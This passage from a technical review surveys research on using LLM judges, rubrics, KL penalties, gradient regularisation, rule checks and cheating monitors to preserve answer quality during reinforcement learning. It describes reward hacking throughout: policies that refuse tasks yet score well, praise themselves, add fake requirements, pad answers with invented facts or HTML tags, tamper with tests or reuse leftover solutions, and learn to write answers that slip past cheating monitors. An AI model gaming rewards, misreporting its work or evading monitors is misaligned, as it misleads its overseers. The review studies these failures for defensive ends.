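The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. The policies trained from Qwen models did less well.

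A reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers produced an even more effective policy, which scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This policy added requirements to the user's request and met them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and to mark down the other answer for ignoring them. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored single answers.

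The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges preserve quality. A developer who looked only at the two scores would have preferred the policy that refused to write an essay. The reasoning judges probably appeared to succeed because distillation passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so answers that exploited the small judge also exploited the large one. The judges trained without distillation probably had other weaknesses, and the gold-standard judge could detect answers that exploited them.

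Adding a target reward would not necessarily stop this strategy. A refusal makes few factual claims, so it would score low on Chen and colleagues' factuality reward. But a refusal can be formal, so a reward for formality would give the policy no reason to avoid refusing.

### What rubrics fix and what they leave out

Rubrics help most when the judge is weak. In the Meta and Yale study, rubrics written by the gold-standard judge raised the agreement of an ordinary Qwen3-14B from 41.7 to 60.9. The judge may still give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, and the rubric may omit something important.

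In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to check its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

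To track hacking, the team checked every 25 steps which criteria the training judge had started to credit since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend.

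The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving until the end of training.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose when the criterion also requires its main side effect. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related point or the general topic instead of the specific claim.

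Better checking didn't solve the second problem. The panel compared the original model with the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

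The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

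Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one policy per setting. But it matches what Ryu and colleagues found with their coverage rubric, which also led to longer and worse answers. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, and a judge used alongside a target reward to preserve quality needs to catch the damage that nobody listed.

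One response is to improve the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a policy's attempts to hack a rubric, then revises the rubric to detect the flaws in the resulting answers. Methods that update rubrics during training, by contrast, can respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

### An experiment with planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge one at a time. The reward was

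$$r = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is an ordinary rubric score from a 27-billion-parameter judge, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a specific format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one of general instructions and one of medical questions.

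Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings. The team dated its start to the first step where there was a clear gap between the total reward and the ordinary score, and high-scoring answers frequently used the feature.

| Feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
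| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contain it, the odds are 0.11 and 0.25, and the ratio is 0.44. Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones spread early, while self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took hundreds of steps longer. This fits the account of why traits spread, since a feature that accompanies good work benefits from the ordinary score as well as the bonus. The pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on six cases and doesn't account for how often each feature appeared. Wang and colleagues suspect that two settings showed no hacking because the feature was rare in them.

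Once hacking had begun, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When prompted for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread most slowly. Its share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

Self-praise did the most damage. The model trained to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 23.7, 31.7 and 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, whose evaluator is also a language model, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus.

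The team intended the bonus to represent a bias, but the reward has the same form as a target reward combined with a quality judge. The bonus rewards one narrow behaviour, and the rubric score covers the whole answer. The rubric score was part of the reward throughout, yet it did not protect quality. In all six settings with hacking, the model did worse on the test closest to its training than the model trained without a bonus, and in four of them it also did worse than the untrained model.

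### When the rubric itself asks for flattery

A judge can also damage answers by applying its instructions correctly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics for desirable social values make a model more sycophantic. The researchers, mostly at Meta, started from 3,602 values seen in real conversations with AI and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

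They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics defined the value largely as agreement. The one for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with one that emphasised its opposite. They then measured inappropriate agreement, the share of responses that endorse or fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

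After 1,000 steps, the rate was higher with the emphasised value in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

The effect is real but small. A judge with a neutral prompt led to a rate of 37.9%, so emphasising a value added about two points. When the team repeated the experiment with 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that results from one small model and selected values don't show how common the problem is in deployed systems. The results do show that a more accurate judge won't fix a badly worded rubric, since it would reward agreement more reliably.

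### Telling answers to the same prompt apart

A judge provides less information to GRPO when it gives many rollouts in a group the same score. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the tie rate, which is the average share of pairs within a group that receive the same reward, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which every rollout receives the same reward.

In their example, six of eight rollouts receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 54%. GRPO would still give the six rollouts an advantage of +0.47 each and the other two −0.28 and −2.56. The update discourages the worst answer but can't favour the best of the six. Failing to separate those six is a loss when the judge supplies the whole reward, but it may be harmless when the judge is a guard, because the target reward can decide among answers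 of acceptable quality.

Their experiments show how three changes to the judging procedure affected ties, accuracy and the trained policies:

| Change | Tie rate | Judge's accuracy | Policy's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Lower in 8 of 8 settings | Lower with the stronger judge, mixed with the weaker | Higher in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict before explanation | No consistent change | Highest in 5 of 8 | Highest in 12 of 16 |
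| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | Higher in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 6 of 16 |

A judge's accuracy and its usefulness as a reward diverged most when the judge gave ratings. The weaker judge became more accurate in three settings, but policies trained with its ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. The stronger judge became less accurate, yet its ratings usually produced better policies. Ratings also made the judges more consistent when they graded the same answer repeatedly, which may have helped.

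The judge's accuracy still matters. Checking all criteria in a single call takes less compute, but it made the judges less accurate and, in most comparisons, lowered the policies' test scores. It also made the weaker judge more lenient, especially towards criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Putting a long rubric in one prompt to save compute is therefore risky with a small judge.

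A judge's scores can correlate with a trusted measure overall even when the judge is poor at telling apart answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

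Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones, and the judge recognised this. Such differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The contribution of this part to the overall correlation is

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

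where 0.26 and 0.19 are the remaining shares of the variance. The other 0.41 or so is agreement about which prompts have better answers on average, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean.

Ties made the problem worse. Although the scale ran to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs. In an example from the study, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74.

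Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped considerably. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. About 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both the 21% and the 61%, and pairwise judging did not always help in stricter tests with four answers. Landesberg didn't train any policies, so the effects on training are inferred. The problem could be worse in GRPO, because the rollouts in a group all come from one policy and may be more alike than the answers in this test, most of which came from different models or prompts.

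### Using only the ranking

If a judge is better at ordering answers than at measuring the distance between them, the algorithm could ignore the distances. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this by replacing GRPO's advantage with

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the rank of rollout $i$ among $G$ rollouts, with 1 for the best. With four rollouts, the advantages are always +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, whether the rewards are far apart or nearly equal. Their argument is that conventional reward models learn from choices between answers. Such data shows which answer is better but provides much weaker evidence of how much better it is.

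The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as summarising and chat. After equal numbers of training steps, GPT-5 usually preferred the rank-trained policy's answers to the GRPO policy's, with win rates mostly between 50% and 60%. Training on ranks reached GRPO's best reward on separate prompts in about half the steps.

Some of this speed probably comes from larger updates. With eight rollouts, the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 1.71 under the ranking formula. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the policy away from the reference model faster. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate might reduce the difference in speed.

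Ranking also suits a reward model better than an LLM judge that often gives ties. Suppose a judge scores four answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. GRPO gives the three good answers an advantage of +0.58 each and the bad one −1.73. If the ranking formula breaks ties at random, one of the good answers gets +2 and another gets −0.67, even though the judge scored them equally. Giving tied answers their average rank would avoid this.

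Ranks don't record the size of a quality loss, which is a more basic problem for a quality guard. If the developer ranks quality separately from the target, the worst answer in a group gets the same penalty whether it is useless or only slightly less clear than the others. Ranking can correct for a badly calibrated scale, but it can't fix a wrong order or separate tied answers, and ties were the main weakness in Landesberg's test.

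### The policy as its own judge

Using the policy to grade its own answers avoids running a second model. *RLSR* (2025) tried this with Qwen 2.5 7B on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. With some judging prompts, the results matched training with an exact checker, but with others the policy found exploits and its grades drifted away from the correct ones. The good results may be largely due to the task, because checking a solution to this puzzle is far easier than finding one, whereas judging whether an essay is good is not much easier than writing a good one.

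*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes experiments from October 2026 that removed almost every constraint. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training rewarded the rating reply only for giving a valid number, so it did not directly encourage high ratings. Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project", and it didn't test which design choices mattered.

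All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed human feelings or professed love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. One learned to announce "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The planted-bias experiment produced the same kind of self-praise, but here nobody had planted it.

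The starting model already tended to give high ratings. In a test before training, 71 of its 248 ratings gave a single number, and 42 of those were 9. Because the ratings barely separated good answers from bad ones, small accidental preferences could determine the direction of training. The judge also changed with the policy, so its standard could shift. These were extreme conditions, with a very small model and questions that mostly have no correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about a system like DeepSeek-V4, which uses rubrics and some human annotation. But if the policy has to be the judge, the result is a good reason to use a frozen copy, which can still give bad answers high ratings but keeps the same standard throughout training.

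### Choosing a judge to guard quality

Most of these experiments used the judge as the whole reward, so applying their results to a judge used alongside a target reward takes some inference. A judge that reasons is the better choice if the developer has the resources to run one, since non-reasoning judges failed in every run of the Meta and Yale study. However, a high score from another language model does not prove that the judge worked, so the developer should also read a sample of the answers for needless refusals and text addressed to a grader.

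The judge's instructions should focus on the damage that the target reward is likely to cause. A policy trained to be brief is likely to omit caveats and leave explanations unfinished. One trained to be warm is likely to agree with false claims, so the rubric should state that a supportive answer still corrects them. A few such criteria and an overall verdict should work better than a long list of facts to include, which pushes the policy towards longer answers.

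Comparing each rollout with the reference model's answer is a practical compromise on format. It uses the judge's greater skill at direct comparison but needs only one comparison per rollout. The verdicts will often tie, which is acceptable as long as the damaged answers are the ones that lose. To choose between candidate judges, a developer can give each one groups of the policy's own rollouts and count how often it scores a damaged answer below a sound answer to the same prompt.

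## What else can protect quality, with a judge or without one?

Besides adding a quality judge to the reward, a developer can limit how far training moves the policy, keep the judge up to date, add rules that a program can check, use a second model to detect cheating, or change the training data. Most of these measures can be combined with a judge. Much of the evidence for them comes from training runs where a judge supplied the reward and the policy learned to exploit it.

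### Staying close to the starting model

Under a KL penalty, a change in the policy lasts only if the reward pays for it. If a feature raises an answer's reward by $\Delta$, the formula behind Shapira and colleagues' theorem implies that training multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the effect on three invented features is:

| Feature | Extra reward | Share of answers before | Share after |
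|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless string that fools the judge | 1.0 | 0.0001% | 2.2% |
| Leaving out a useful example | 0.24 | 37.5% | 87% |
| A clearer way of explaining | 0.24 | 1% | 10% |

Without a penalty, the meaningless string, the missing examples and the clearer explanations would all keep spreading. The penalty holds back the string because the starting model almost never writes it. It does little about the missing examples because the starting model already leaves examples out often and needs only a modest change to do so most of the time. The penalty doesn't measure quality, so it also holds back the clearer explanations. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would keep the share of answers without an example at 49%, but the share with clearer explanations would reach only 1.6%.

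A KL penalty protects well against answers that no ordinary model would write, but poorly against the gradual loss of caveats, examples or firm corrections. It takes little compute, because the reference model only computes the probabilities of text that the policy has already written. Its larger drawback is that it limits how much the policy learns.

A weak KL penalty may not stop even unusual exploits. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems where it could earn full marks by tampering with the tests. Every run included a KL penalty, but on hard problems with no other protection, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs. Passing the tests earned 3 points, which may have been far more than the penalty took away.

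### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a restriction that lets the policy move freely from its starting point but steers it away from sharp peaks in the reward. On a sharp peak, a small change to the policy's parameters would lose much of the score. They argue that exploits often sit on such peaks, because fooling a judge can depend on exact details such as formatting. Two answers that mean nearly the same thing should be similar in true quality, so a judge that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one.

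The method, called gradient regularisation, maximises

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the restriction. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists how quickly the average reward would change with each parameter, and its length $\lVert \nabla J \rVert$ measures how steep the reward is at that point. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, computes the gradient again on the same rollouts and compares the two. In one of their setups, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% longer.

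They tested it on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge saw the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response with its reasoning, and gave a score from 1 to 5. Without protection, the judge's scores rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to fill its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training with this judge and after training with an exact checker:

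| Protection | 0.5B policy, checker | 1.5B policy, checker | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With a reliable reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 points. With the judge, it prevented an almost total collapse in the larger policy but raised the smaller one's accuracy by only 3.5 points, about the variation between repeated runs. Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in every case. Even so, policies trained with the judge remained 8 to 15 points behind those trained with the checker, and this judge was given the correct answer, which a quality judge usually isn't.

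The reward in the checker runs had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format, and the format was much easier to learn. Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned the format at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularisation made its formatting slightly worse and its accuracy better. The method may therefore also help in training a narrow behaviour, when the policy learns an easy target reward, such as one for brevity, at the expense of a harder quality reward.

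Gradient regularisation also worked with a conventional reward model. After training on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without protection, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. The two methods differed by less than two percentage points for both smaller policies. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results, so the win rates don't show whether people would agree.

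A compromise is to keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing. The drawback for preserving quality is that, in theory, after ten rounds the policy can move as far from the original model as it could under a single penalty a tenth as strong.

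The main doubt about gradient regularisation is whether the reward errors that matter for quality are sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer a policy towards a broad region where the reward is wrong, and could cause reward hacking there, though they saw no such case. A judge's bias towards flattery or confident language may well form such a region, because thousands of different wordings would earn the higher score. Their theory also treats answers as points in a continuous space with a known distance between them, which fits text only loosely. In the runs without protection, the gradient's length increased as the hacking began, so it can serve as a warning sign that takes little compute, but a flat error wouldn't trigger it.

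### Renewing the judge

A judge can become less reliable as the policy's answers change. One remedy is to pause training periodically, have experts assess the policy's latest answers, and update the judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks with no correct answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. Each judge started as a copy of the policy, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed assessment and a score.

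They measured success as the share of a performance gap recovered. Zero means no improvement over the starting model in the expert's eyes, and 100% means as much improvement as training directly on the expert's scores, which takes around 100,000 expert assessments. The table also shows how many times fewer assessments each method needed:

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
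| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on few assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the judge's prompt as a rubric based on the expert's comments helped with the stories, but almost all the gain came from the first update. On research plans, it did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Fine-tuning the judge to reproduce the expert's assessments worked much better. For stories, the version that used the fewest assessments started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 training steps.

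The written comments were essential. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update when the judge was trained only to predict the expert's scores, on as much data as the most expensive version. A judge trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, so experts might not need to give scores. Choosing the answers on which the judge seemed most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

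Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse the damage once a policy had over-optimised. So when they updated the judge through its prompt, they had the expert check 100 answers every 50 steps and tried to stop training before the expert's scores fell far. A developer who updates a judge should also keep earlier copies of the policy and return to one of them if quality has dropped.

The savings are large only compared with having an expert grade every rollout. If a person needed ten minutes per story, the first 3,000 assessments would take 500 hours. A language model is also a more consistent expert than a group of people. The study covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The judge supplied the whole reward in these experiments. A judge that only has to catch damage might need fewer updates, but nobody seems to have measured this.

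### Fixed rules beside the judge

A program can check for some faults without a judge, such as an answer that is empty, contains text addressed to a grader, breaks a required format or switches language. These checks take almost no compute, and persuasive writing can't change their results.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a judge was too lenient about a fault of this kind. They trained Qwen3.5-27B as an agent on programming, terminal and office tasks, with no KL penalty. In the office tasks, the model had to call tools such as email and calendar programs in an exact format. The reward combined automatic checks with the verdicts of a much larger judge.

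The grading hardly penalised calls that failed. At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward of 1.0 although the system had rejected its calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 office rollouts that the team checked contained rejected calls, and the rejections affected 94.3% of turns. The office reward then collapsed because the model needed working tool calls to finish its tasks.

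It took three attempts to repair the training:

| Restarted from | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each malformed call, down to zero | Deteriorated by step 146 |
| Step 130 | Also halve the length limit and cut the maximum turns from 150 to 50 | Collapsed by step 187 |
| Step 170 | Also end the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call | Stable to step 270 |

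Under the first penalty, a successful rollout with two malformed calls still earned 0.8, and errors after the tenth didn't reduce the reward further. The final rule fixes both problems by withholding the entire reward if any call is malformed. It works like a quality gate, except that a program, not a judge, does the checking. The team also stopped giving credit for actions the model only claimed to have taken, and required evidence from the tools' output.

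Each of these repairs was added on top of the earlier ones in a single project, so we can't tell which were necessary. The final version ran for 100 steps without trouble, while earlier repairs failed after 76 and 57 steps, which is encouraging but not a wide margin.

Sometimes the better safeguard is to remove the opportunity to cheat. In an early run, the same model found copies of finished code in leftover files and used them in 12.3% of its rollouts on one type of programming task. Those rollouts made up 42.8% of all rewarded rollouts. The team deleted the files and protected the tests from changes.

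Rules only catch exploits that somebody has thought of, and a policy may switch to another exploit, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first one. It is easy to write a rule that catches an empty phrase but hard to write one that catches a polite failure to correct the user. Rules are most useful for removing crude exploits, so that the judge only has to catch faults that require reading the answer.

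### A second model that looks for cheating

A monitor here is a model that checks whether an answer earned its reward dishonestly. This task is narrower than a quality judge's task of rating how good the answer is, and it may be easier.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested how well language models detect cheating in finished work. They gave programming agents 154 hard problems in folders where they could read and edit the tests. An agent could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program or by changing the tests. The researchers compared a language-model monitor with two simpler methods: hidden tests and an alarm for changes to the test files.

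The monitor did best. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 made no known errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Hidden tests added little. Three programs passed all of them by using a shortcut that happened to work on the test cases, and some legitimate programs failed one because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. The file alarm went off six times when Google's agent deleted a test file after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

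These results rest on only 12 real cases among 308 solutions. The researchers reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a trick that every method missed would probably not appear in the count. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, GPT-5 made four errors, though people could reasonably disagree about most of them.

More importantly, the agents in that study weren't learning from the monitor's verdicts. Wong and colleagues did train on such verdicts, penalising Qwen3-4B whenever a monitor flagged suspected cheating. The monitor was either a language model or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. Both gave limited protection when applied in the straightforward way. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the policy learned to write answers that the monitor accepted.

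A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how much accuracy it would keep during training. Several language models did about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. An artificial monitor that made its mistakes at random protected the policy better than real monitors with similar accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for the policy to learn. A small penalty didn't discourage cheating, while under a large one the reward mainly trained the policy to avoid detection.

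One of their tasks closely resembles training with a quality judge. The model wrote short biographies, and its reward combined the number of facts, the share that were true and a judge's score for overall quality. The model still learned to add invented facts, because the extra detail raised the reward more than the false statements lowered it. Neither the quality judge nor the KL penalty prevented this. A monitor used in the obvious way didn't help either, but a more capable monitor with a lower alarm threshold almost eliminated the problem.

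On medical questions, where the reward gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, a similar redesign reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without that loophole. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method removed reward hacking completely without some loss of performance. They trained only one small policy, on tasks where they already knew the loophole. A developer who doesn't know what the policy will exploit would find this harder, and must also pay for a second model to read every rollout.

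### Mixing the narrow task into ordinary training

A judge used only on the prompts for the narrow behaviour can't catch damage on other prompts, as in the case of OpenAI's goblins. Mixing ordinary prompts into the training addresses this directly, because the ordinary reward can counteract a bad habit that spreads to them.

Suppose training mixes 5% narrow prompts with 95% ordinary ones. The reward on the narrow prompts gives a bad habit a push of +0.06, and the ordinary reward gives it a push of −0.01. If the habit carries over fully between prompts, the total is 0.05 × 0.06 − 0.95 × 0.01 = −0.0065, and the habit declines. If the ordinary reward is neutral towards the habit, the total is +0.003, and mixing only slows its spread. Mixing also helps less with damage that appears only on the narrow prompts.

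*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to invented conversations testing traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard training, and a comparison model received only standard training with the same amount of compute.

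The mixed model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations that weren't part of training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. These evaluations covered subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a significant decline. Jagadeesh and colleagues also write that the training did not impair the model's ability to follow instructions.

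Another model was trained on the same 5% with a reward for general helpfulness, to check whether the conversations themselves caused the gains. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. A general quality reward therefore isn't a substitute for the target reward when training a narrow behaviour.

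The experiment shows that a developer can change specific traits with 5% of the training and few measured losses. It doesn't show that the other 95% prevented losses, because no model was trained on the trait conversations alone. The evaluations also concentrate on safety and health, so a decline in something else, such as the clarity of ordinary explanations, might have gone unnoticed. In another run, training only on conversations about health improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects, which suggests that an unwanted habit could spread just as widely.

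Mixing different kinds of task within each update may also help protect quality. Zhang and colleagues compared two schedules for the four kinds of task in their second training stage. When each update used only one kind, the reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25 and the model began to misuse its tools. When every update contained all four kinds, training stayed stable. Their explanation is that the three updates on other tasks between office updates changed how the model called its tools, while the rollouts for the next office update still came from an older copy of the model. The problem may be milder when rollouts always come from the current policy, but putting narrow and ordinary prompts in the same batch is an easy precaution.

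The difficulty of the prompts also matters. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their programming problems with easier ones, which raised the share the model could solve before training from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, the model then learned to cheat in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and started about 70 steps later on average. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

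Mixing takes little extra work for a company that already has a large training programme, since it only has to replace a small part of that programme. Someone who starts from a published model usually lacks the original prompts and rewards and must build a substitute, which would probably need a quality judge for ordinary questions.

### Training one behaviour after another

A developer could also train the narrow behaviour and response quality in separate stages, in either order. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested both orders on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models acted as agents in 144 simulated tasks, and a language model scored each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained the models with DPO on pairs of attempts with clearly different scores.

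In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records, which scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

To measure how much of the first stage survived the second, Plaut defined persistence as

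$$\text{persistence of safety} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then help}} - S_{\text{help only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{help only}}}$$

where each $S$ is the safety score after the training named in its subscript. If training on safety alone leads to a score of 2.5 and training on helpfulness alone leads to 1.5, a model that ends at 2.34 after both has kept 84% of the difference. This was the actual average. In the opposite order, helpfulness hardly survived, with an average persistence of 0.11 or 0.04 depending on a training setting.

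So the later stage of training didn't always override the earlier one. Training these models for helpfulness after safety recovered only a little of the lost helpfulness, while training them for safety after helpfulness erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain. Training on the average of both scores didn't avoid the trade-off either. Across all the trained models, helpfulness fell as safety rose, roughly along a straight line ($R^2 = 0.77$), and the combined training produced another point on that line.

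The training data included attempts that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, for instance by looking up the missing information before acting. The models didn't learn to do this, possibly because there were far fewer training pairs for the combined score than for the other scores. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case safety persisted because the training did little to weaken it. Plaut was careful to score each trained model with a different judge from the one that had produced its training data.

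These results concern DPO on one benchmark, so they may not carry over to GRPO, where the policy can discover new answers during training. Still, given these results, planning to repair quality later is risky. The experiments took about 400 GPU-days in total, mostly because each of the many combinations of model, order and setting needed its own run.

### How do the alternatives compare with a quality judge?

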